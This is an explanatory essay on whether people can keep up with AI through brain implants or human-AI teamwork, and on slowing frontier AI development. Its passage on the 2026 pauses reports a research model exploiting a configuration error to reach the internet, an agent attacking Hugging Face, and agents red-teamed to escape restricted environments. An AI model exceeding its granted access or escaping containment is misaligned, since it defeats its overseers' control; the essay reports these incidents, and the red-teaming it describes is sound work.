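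His objection about translation has weakened more than the others. Each brain represents ideas in its own way, so thoughts can't simply be copied between people as files are between computers that share standard formats. Decoders have partly solved this problem for reading brain signals. They learn a new person's patterns from a few dozen sentences, and Neuralink hopes to pool data from many people so that they need even fewer. But these decoders deal mainly with movement and speech, which the motor cortex organises in a broadly similar way in everyone. Nobody has recorded one person's understanding of a subject such as tax law and written it into another person's brain.

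Bostrom concluded that a real increase in intelligence would require artificial replacements for most of what the brain does. Engineers who could build those would already have human-level AI, and they could run it without surgery. The progress of AI since 2014 supports his argument because it has not depended on implants.

### Could extra brain tissue keep up?

*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares adding brain implants, brain organoids or both as ways for people to keep up with advanced AI. Brain organoids are small clumps of brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells. Kitamura concludes that implants alone will not be enough.

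Kitamura starts from consent, assuming that a decision is a person's own only if the processing that makes it valid happens in her brain. A machine can help, but she can exchange information with it only as fast as her brain can handle. This limits the decisions she can truly make, however powerful the machine becomes. Organoids would raise that limit because he counts them as part of her brain. But he also assumes that larger organoids are more likely to change who she is, so he favours combining organoids with a machine, which needs less new tissue.

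These conclusions come from a model, not experiments, and depend heavily on its assumptions. Kitamura assumes that organoids can grow without limit, although real ones are tiny and hard to supply with blood. He also assumes that AI improves exponentially, so it soon passes any fixed limit. If AI ability doubles every year, an implant that doubles a person's ability lets her keep up for one extra year, and one that multiplies it by ten, for a little over three.

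Organoids could keep pace in this model only if they grew exponentially too. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms. If ability rose in proportion to brain tissue, someone who had to double her ability every year would need about 1.4 tonnes of extra tissue after ten years.

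## Do people working with AI keep up with AI working alone?

Far more people have been paired with an AI system in experiments than have received brain implants. Supporters of merging often assume that such pairs will keep outperforming AI working alone, and that the human partner will remain useful and in charge as the machine improves. Nick Land's theory implies that people will instead end up slowing the machine down.

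A person can be in charge of an AI without improving its results, just as a racehorse's owner decides where it runs but doesn't make it faster. Most experiments measure only whether the person improves the results, so they are better evidence about whether people are useful than about whether they are in control.

### Licklider's interim

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), who later funded some of the research that led to the internet, gave an early account of this kind of partnership. He compared it to the mutual dependence of a fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went to getting ready to think. Once he spent several hours putting six sets of measurements into comparable form, and then a few seconds learning what he wanted to know. He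 hoped computers would take over the preparation, while people would set the goals, propose hypotheses and judge the results.

Licklider did not expect this arrangement to be permanent. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years" and conceded that machines alone would probably do most of the important thinking in the distant future. The partnership would fill "a fairly long interim" before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left about fifteen years to use the partnership, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

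He did not count some automated systems of his day as partnerships, because people in them did mainly the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines". An operator in such a system resembles the factory workers Marx described, and her job lasts until someone works out how to automate it.

### The chess players

Chess has already been through something like Licklider's interim. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3 in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without one a month earlier. He concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

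Two amateurs using three computers won a 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament, in which people could use any computers they liked, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen had US ratings of 1685 and 1398, far below a master's 2200, but they beat teams of strong grandmasters. On 15 June, four days before that report, when four players were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) had concluded that the most powerful chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

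Kasparov discussed the tournament in a 2010 essay quoted in The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010). He wrote that a strong player with a fairly weak laptop could also defeat Hydra, a chess supercomputer. In his view, the amateurs won because they directed their machines so well. "Weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong humans who used their machines less well. This is encouraging because people can learn a better process more easily than they can become grandmasters.

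But that was only one tournament. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, later made a much larger comparison in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used Stockfish 4, a stronger engine from 2013, to check the moves in 850 performances by freestyle teams between 2005 and 2008 and about as many by engines playing alone. Two equally good groups would each have filled about half the places in his rankings. Even in these years, the best for freestyle chess, the teams' lead over engines depended on how Regan measured it. They took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same moves as Stockfish, but not quite half when he ranked players by the average size of their mistakes.

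The lead did not last. Chow (2010), in *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, wrote that the amount a human can contribute "keeps shrinking", and noted that the famous tournament took place two years before a much stronger engine, Rybka, won the world computer championship. By 2024, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), engines had been too strong for such teams to make sense "for years". A program now also chooses between engines that disagree, which had been one of the human's main jobs. Nobody recorded when people stopped adding strength. A human contribution is also hard to detect in top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days, because nearly every game is a draw.

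Chess is unusually easy to automate because its rules define winning exactly, and an engine can learn which moves lead to a win by playing millions of games against itself. When a town is deciding whether to build a bypass, its residents disagree about what would count as success, and they can build the road only once. People may therefore remain useful for much longer in work of this kind. But chess shows that a partnership between people and computers can be very productive and still be temporary, as Licklider expected.

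### When a pair does better than either partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The second difference was small, at −0.23 on a scale called Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores.

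The result depended heavily on which partner was better. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (effect size g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team ran the same kind of experiment on different tasks. In identifying birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI alone 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55%, the AI alone 73% and the pair 69%.

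Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A little arithmetic supports this. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each decide whether a patient has a disease, and their mistakes are independent. If the doctor is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, then when they disagree the doctor is right with probability

h(1 − a) ÷ [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

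For a doctor who is right 80% of the time, this gives:

| AI's accuracy alone | How often the doctor is right when they disagree | Most the pair could gain over its better member |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 12 percentage points |
| 80% | 50% | 16 points |
| 95% | 17% | 4 points |
| 99% | 4% | 0.8 points |

The last column assumes that someone always knows whether to believe the doctor or the AI, but in practice the doctor has to guess. She improves on the AI only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. This becomes much harder as the AI improves, because if her own ability stays the same, most of their disagreements will be her mistakes.

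The hotel reviews fit this pattern. If the person and the AI made mistakes independently, always choosing correctly between their answers could have given 88% accuracy, while accepting every AI answer would have given 73%. The pairs got 69%, so the people presumably had useful knowledge but used it in the wrong cases.

The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, g was −0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making a picture, it was +0.19. The gain in creation tasks was not statistically significant, because it was based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In more than 95% of the systems they examined, the AI gave advice and a person made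 the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the job to the person and the AI in advance.

These experiments also included only tasks that a person and an AI system could each do alone, which leaves out the tasks where partnership may help most. The better partner alone is not always the right comparison, either. Where the law requires a doctor to make the decision, a hospital needs to know whether AI improves the doctor's decisions, and in these experiments it usually did.

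### Newer AI systems

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI using 420 newer papers. Pairs again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better partner working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is lower than the earlier −0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so it doesn't show that pairs are falling further behind. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included AI working alone. The rest could show that AI helped people, but not whether people helped the AI.

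Pairs did better in both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Vaccaro and colleagues also worked with AI to produce the paper. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, while the three researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They describe this check as "a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study". Using AI agents made a very large review possible, but mistakes in the papers the researchers didn't check could have gone unnoticed.

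In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think the original experiments were unfair to people. A typical participant completed about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and without finding out which answers were right. Nobody could learn when to trust an AI system under those conditions. Of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, only ten gave participants feedback. Where participants received explanations from the AI but no feedback, g was −0.31. Where they received both, it was +0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative.

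They are probably right that people can learn to be better partners. Learning when to defer would have raised the hotel-review pairs from 69% to at least 73%. To beat the AI, though, people would have to recognise its mistakes, and as it improves they have fewer mistakes to learn from. Feedback is also slow or missing in many jobs. A judge, for example, never finds out what the defendants she kept in jail would have done if released.

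### Medicine and forecasting

Medical trials have had mixed results. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual reference sources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2025 trial with 92 doctors, the same researchers tested decisions about treatment and care. GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by 6.5 points, to about the level it reached alone, so the doctors' input added nothing measurable. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably widen the gap. But the cases were already written up, and in a clinic somebody first has to notice the patient's symptoms.

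Dividing the work between people and AI has had better results. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, an AI system sorted the scans of about 53,000 women by risk. One radiologist read most of the low-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones. In a comparison group of similar size, two radiologists read every scan, as usual. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and the radiologists did 44% less reading. The trial shows that AI can direct radiologists to the scans where a second opinion is most useful, but it doesn't show how much the radiologists added, because it did not test AI without them.

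Forecasting experiments have found that AI helps people too. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to make six predictions, such as the future value of an exchange rate. People with an advanced AI assistant were 24–28% more accurate than people with a weaker one. This held even when the researchers told the assistant to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen. Perhaps any detailed discussion improves a forecast, or people ignored the bad advice. The researchers only compared people using different assistants, so the study doesn't show whether these people forecast better than AI would have alone.

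### Human review as a bottleneck in software

Programmers have more experience working with AI than almost anyone. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial was small and its tools are now out of date, but it is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

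*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is accepted. Ten months later the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests, and AI contributed to about 90% of them. After allowing for other changes at the company, the paper estimates that AI multiplied output by about 1.5.

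The company's total output of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers covered 84%, up from about 19%.

Because the total had grown so much, people still commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers had to undo, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. They warn that this measure would miss many defects, including code that works today but will be hard to maintain. They also chose an unusually favourable company, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and gains in its older code were small.

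Human review has also become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude, its AI model, writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company described this as an example of Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before, so if writing code takes 60% of a team's time and reviewing it takes 40%, even instant writing would make the whole job only 2.5 times faster. The same law limits what a faster brain implant could do.

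Developers disagree about how much code people should review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the company StrongDM, which tells its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Other developers want people to keep the final decision, or to review only the most important changes. Human approval can also become a formality. The Daily AI Digest reported in August 2026 that users of Anthropic's coding assistant had approved 97% of its requests for permission. The approved requests may all have been harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything may also approve a rare harmful request.

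### How much AI research still needs people

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its agents now do 3.1 working days' worth of work for each day its human researchers do. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI also reports that people still set priorities, judge ideas and decide whether to release a system, which is close to the role Licklider gave them.

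Anthropic rates AI's role in its research on a scale from zero, where AI has no part, to five, where it works with no human involved. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) reports that in August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level four, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at level three or higher, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was fully autonomous.

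Both sets of figures come from companies that sell AI, and no outsider has checked them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic worked from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The numbers are also easy to misread, because an intervention might be a vital correction or a reminder to save a file, and OpenAI's figure for successful tasks leaves out those that failed. But a company is unlikely to exaggerate how often its agents need help, so the finding that people still matter is fairly credible.

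The change between February and August matters more for the future than either figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives another example, a test in which AI reproduces the results of published research from the original data and code. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than deciding which question to ask, but it used to be a useful job for a junior researcher.

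Supervision is also changing. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Automated monitors check what they do and flag roughly 100,000 records a week, of which about 50 reach a person. People can still be in charge, as the head of a large company is, but they depend on machines to identify what needs their attention.

### Does relying on AI weaken people's skills?

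A person who checks an AI system has to keep the ability to do so. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to help them find growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI before it was introduced with 648 done without it afterwards. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. They may have come to rely on the AI to show them where to look. But the study was not randomised, and changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may also have contributed to the drop.

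Experiments on learning provide stronger evidence about cause. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes in a Turkish high school, with nearly a thousand students, to practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that nobody could use AI for. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, so the damage came from the way students used AI. In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a similar experiment with 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar tool. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others.

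These two experiments tested people who were still learning, and neither followed them for long. Losing a skill also matters less if nobody needs it. Few people can calculate a square root by hand, and calculators have not made engineers worse at their jobs. But unlike a calculator, AI still makes mistakes that someone has to catch. If the doctor in the table relied on AI until her own accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, she would contribute less and be less able to notice the AI's mistakes. With an AI that was 95% accurate, she would be right in only 11% of their disagreements instead of 17%.

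### When a person helps and when a person slows the pair

People add most when they have information the AI lacks, such as what a patient said on the way out of the room, or when they are better at the task and can recognise the AI's mistakes. They can also add a lot by choosing the problem and deciding what counts as a good answer. They are most likely to make the result worse when the AI is better at the task, they have the same information it has, and their job is to approve or overrule each answer. Many employers still give people this job because it seems to keep a human in control.

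Speed makes this harder. If an AI agent finishes a task in ten minutes and then waits a day for approval, a competitor who skips the approval will be far ahead within a week. Land describes this pressure, and He and colleagues observed something like it inside a single company, without any superintelligence. The company responded by reducing the human's share of the checking. It had a choice, since it could have hired more reviewers or produced less code, but competition made those options harder to choose.

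An organisation can have good reasons to keep a person in charge even if doing so lowers average performance. A bank that requires two signatures on a large payment accepts some delay to prevent theft or a rare disaster. An AI system that is right 99% of the time may still need such a check if its errors could kill someone. But the second signature protects the bank only if the person signing has read the document. At the company He and colleagues studied, human reviewers approved about half of all changes without any written comment, and we can't tell from the records how many of those reviewers understood the code.

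## Does the prospect of merging argue for faster or slower AI development?

The prospect of merging can be a reason to want faster or slower AI development, depending on why people want to merge. Someone who mainly hopes for better health and a sharper mind can argue for speed, because AI may help engineers build the devices that merging requires. Someone who wants to merge so that AI doesn't leave humans behind has a reason to want delay, because the devices need to be ready before that happens. Neither reason is of much use if Land is right that nobody can affect the pace, a view he has usually held and Altman suggested in 2017.

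### Can anyone choose the speed?

Altman said only that scientific advances happen "eventually", which makes his claim easier to believe but less useful. It could be true whether superhuman AI arrives in 2030 or 2130, a difference that matters greatly to everyone alive now.

Some of Land's readers go further and drop the question of speed. A reading list on the website Neon Vagabond defends "unconditional accelerationism", which tries to describe the process beneath all the rival versions, and objects to critics who reduce the subject to "gotta go fast". On this view, accelerationism is more a description of what modern life feels like than a programme. That may be a fair account of the philosophy, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to allow a new data centre.

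Effective accelerationists base their version on physics. They claim that every advanced civilisation is drawn towards superhuman AI and must expand or die. Samuel Hammond takes much of this seriously, but in an essay republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, he compares the change to water freezing. He argues that civilisation may be bound to enter a new phase, but that physics does not determine which one, and some possible phases are much better for people than others.

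People have also held back technologies that physics allows. Scientists have been able to clone mammals since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, yet dozens of countries forbid cloning people and nobody is known to have done it. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, and their colleagues complied. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Attempts at restraint have also failed. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme to make them.

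Cloning is a weak precedent for delaying AI because there was almost no demand for clones. Nuclear weapons are a better one, since many governments wanted them badly. Inspectors could limit their spread partly because enriching uranium takes large, conspicuous plants. Training the most advanced AI also takes large, conspicuous buildings, but a trained model, unlike a bomb, can be copied as a file. These precedents show that a powerful technology can be delayed for decades, but not that AI will be.

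### The pauses of 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools that a slowdown would need, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. The signatories evidently thought that people could choose the speed of AI development but did not yet have the means to.

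Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in September. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up, though he added that progress would "still seem fast". The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

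OpenAI stopped training its most capable models that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

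Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It had postponed the start of its next model's pre-training, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued.

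Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that Anthropic's delay is significant. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough to continue. It released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. *Same Song, New Ticker* does accept that something was postponed, because Anthropic mentioned the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement would be a legal risk.

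Competitors also kept releasing models. OpenAI released two in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, and Google released four between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The US government was not asking anyone to stop. In late September President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" AI.

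The pauses refute the claim that nobody can choose the speed of AI development, since two of the companies under the most competitive pressure chose to stop some of their work. But these were not decisions to develop AI more slowly, because both companies stopped to fix something and planned to carry on afterwards.

### What would it take to slow everyone?

A lasting limit would have to bind every company that could build the most advanced AI, and no current limit does. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) noted in August that there was no formal agreement to slow down, though several people have since proposed one.

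Amodei wants a law to slow frontier AI, because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everyone. He thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. Under his plan, summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training or release of models whose safety measures were inadequate for their abilities. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successor. Anthropic is testing its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety research.

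A waiting period would directly slow the positive feedback that Land thought nobody could control. Suppose each generation of AI halves the time needed to build the next, starting from six months. The build times (six months, three months, one and a half, and so on) never total more than a year, so in theory an unlimited number of generations could arrive within one. With a compulsory 90-day wait between generations, no more than about four could arrive in a year, however quickly the machines worked. A 14-day wait would allow 26. But the limit holds only if every developer obeys it, and someone has to decide which work counts as safety research.

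Pachocki proposed a different limit in November. He wants companies to compare their models by how well they predict the next piece of text, and to agree not to pass a certain score until they can properly monitor models that do. This would at least give them a common measure. But according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), newer reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, and the proposal didn't specify a first threshold.

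American companies might be able to slow down without Chinese ones overtaking them, though many people object that they could not. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink America's lead, though probably not eliminate it.

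This is a good answer to the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead. It is less helpful to someone who wants to delay AI by ten years, because a lead of seven or even fourteen months would run out long before then unless China agreed to the delay.

### The case for speed

People who want to merge with machines can argue that AI will help build the connection between brain and computer. It already does, since speech implants depend on language models to turn noisy brain signals into sentences. More capable AI might find better materials for electrodes or work out how groups of neurons represent ideas.

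However, AI can speed up only some of this work. Finding out whether an implant is still safe after five years takes five years, even with better AI. AI that could compress decades of brain research into a few months would presumably already outperform human scientists, so people who wanted to merge in order to keep up with AI would get their implants after they had fallen behind. The argument works better for people who want to merge for its own sake and don't mind when AI overtakes them.

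Delaying AI could also delay treatments that would save lives. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He feels this urgency but still wants to slow down, because he thinks building AI too fast is reckless. These positions are compatible, but even with a cautious slowdown, some people may die whom faster development would have saved.

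Effective accelerationists also argue that limits on AI concentrate power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made this argument in response to Amodei's second essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he objected that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks that rules requiring many lawyers for compliance will protect the companies that can afford those lawyers.

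Amodei's plan partly answers the second objection, because it would apply only to companies at the frontier, not small ones. It doesn't fully answer the first, because an official with the power to forbid training runs could use it for political reasons. Courts and clear procedures reduce this danger but don't remove it. But a race concentrates power too. A few companies already own most of the chips and data centres, and if AI can improve itself, the leader may become impossible to catch. Someone who fears concentrated power therefore has reason to fear both badly designed limits and having no limits at all.

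### Would anyone have time to merge?

AI is clearly improving much faster than the devices that might connect people to it. Cursor control by implant has become only about three times as fast since 2017, while Claude took six months to go from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it, though these figures measure different things. Altman's company Merge Labs expects to need decades, but he says the singularity has already begun. If both are right, people will merge with AI long after the singularity began, even though merging was supposed to help them survive it.

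A race would also make merging more dangerous for the people who tried it. A healthy person considering an implant would want to know how earlier users had fared after ten years, but under enough pressure from employers or rivals, she might get one with only ten months of results available. People in a hurry also wouldn't have time for the route to a new kind of brain that Chalmers considers safest, which is to replace the old one a little at a time with long gaps between steps.

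So anyone who regards merging as protection should want AI to slow down while work on augmentation continues. But a delay alone would help only temporarily. If AI later improves as fast as it does now, an implant that doubles a person's abilities will let her keep up with AI for only a short time, as Kitamura's model implied. Besides the delay, she would need a limit on how far AI could get ahead of people.

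Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested something like this a few hours after Amodei's November essay. According to UA.News, they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits would suit a plan for merging because they could rise as people became more capable, though Altman and Brockman did not present them that way. They would be very hard to enforce, since there is no agreed way to measure how much smarter than a human a machine is.

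### Halting AI and making people smarter

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about AI, call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. They expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they still seem to want superintelligence built eventually, and suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity build it safely.

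Yudkowsky and Soares separate augmentation from merging. They would improve human brains biologically and keep machines out of the process until people were ready. That order makes sense if the main obstacle is that nobody alive is smart enough to make a superintelligence safe. It also requires the ban to last a long time, because a child conceived this year would not finish a doctorate until about 2050, and one generation of scientists might not be enough.

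The most serious objection is that cleverer people might also build AI faster. Someone able to solve the alignment problem might also find a way to train a powerful system on ordinary computers, and a ban enforced by counting chips would then fail. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that these people would be working under a ban and would understand the danger better than anyone. But intelligent people already disagree about the danger, and many of them work for AI companies. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) lists cognitive enhancement among the things that could lower the risk from AI. The effect would depend on what the enhanced people chose to work on, and no known gene would make them cautious about AI.

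### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive now and reaches a very different conclusion from Yudkowsky and Soares. In his 2026 paper, he compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation on someone with a fatal illness. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the illness will. About 170,000 people already die every day from causes unrelated to AI.

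He first compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that a superintelligence which did not kill everyone would keep people as healthy as 20-year-olds. Healthy people of that age in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. At that rate a person would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

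(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. Bostrom does not present this as an acceptable risk. It follows from the assumption about lifespan, and if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the figure would fall to 33%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also models waiting while researchers make AI safer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each extra year reduces the risk from AI by more than people's risk of dying from ordinary causes that year. The best delay depends on the starting risk and how fast it falls. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8.1 months. If it halves each year, the best delay is 2.6 years, because each year of waiting removes more risk. If the risk never falls, there is no reason to wait.

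That result depends heavily on one simplification. Bostrom assumes that people face the same chance of dying every year until AI arrives, so an average of 40 remaining years means that 2.5% of people die each year. The 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Using 0.8% in his equations and changing nothing else raises the best delay from about eight months to almost eleven years. Neither rate is exactly right, since people become more likely to die as they age, but 0.8% is much closer for the next few years.

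His other assumptions change the answer too. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it is best to start at once. When he adds a dislike of gambling with one's life to both assumptions, the best delay is just over a year.

Bostrom also distinguishes slowing AI development from delaying the launch of a finished system. He thinks safety research will advance fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, so in many of his scenarios it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the plan treats the launch as the dangerous moment, and the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face had not been launched. It was still being tested, which is what Bostrom's pause is for.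 The pause would also have to begin when the leading company had the most to gain by not pausing.

He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, or computing power could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden leap when it ended. He also says that his calculations do not by themselves imply any policy. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, which Haggstrom calls abhorrent. That label fits the paper's advice to develop advanced AI quickly, but it fits less well with the advice to pause before full deployment, which few accelerationists recommend.

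### A ten-year delay, worked through

A simpler calculation makes the main choice easier to see. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that 0.8% of people die each year, that AI built now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that if it doesn't, it ends ordinary deaths. If developers build it now, each person alive today has an 80% chance of surviving. If they wait ten years, 0.992¹⁰, or 92.3%, of today's people will still be alive to face whatever risk remains. Calling that risk r, the delay is better for them when

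0.923 × (1 − r) > 0.80

so r must be below about 13%. A delay that cut the risk from 20% to 15% would cost more of today's people their lives than it saved. To get below 13% in ten years, researchers would have to remove about 4% of the remaining risk each year.

The threshold rises if AI would do less for people's health, or if people who have not been born yet count.

| What AI does if it goes well | Whose lives count | A ten-year delay pays if the risk falls below |
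|---|---|---|
| Ends ordinary deaths | People alive today | 13.3% |
| Halves the ordinary death rate | People alive today | 16.7% |
| Does not change the death rate | People alive today | 20% |
| Ends ordinary deaths | People alive today and 100 billion future people | 19.5% |

If AI would not prevent ordinary deaths, the people who die during a ten-year delay would have died anyway, so any reduction in the risk of extinction is a gain. Even if the delay did not reduce the risk, it would postpone the danger by ten years. If 100 billion future people count equally with people alive today, cutting the risk by half a percentage point is enough to justify the delay, because extinction would prevent all of their lives.

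Waiting also puts the future at risk, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. McAleese separates the one-off danger of creating superintelligence from dangers that build up every year without it, such as nuclear war. He guessed in 2022 that a year of alignment research might reduce the risk from AI by about one percentage point. On that estimate, a delay is worthwhile unless other threats to humanity's survival add more than one percentage point of risk a year. Asteroids and volcanoes add almost nothing, but engineered diseases might add a good deal. If a ten-year wait carried a 2% chance of another catastrophe killing everyone, the last figure in the table would fall from 19.5% to about 17.9%.

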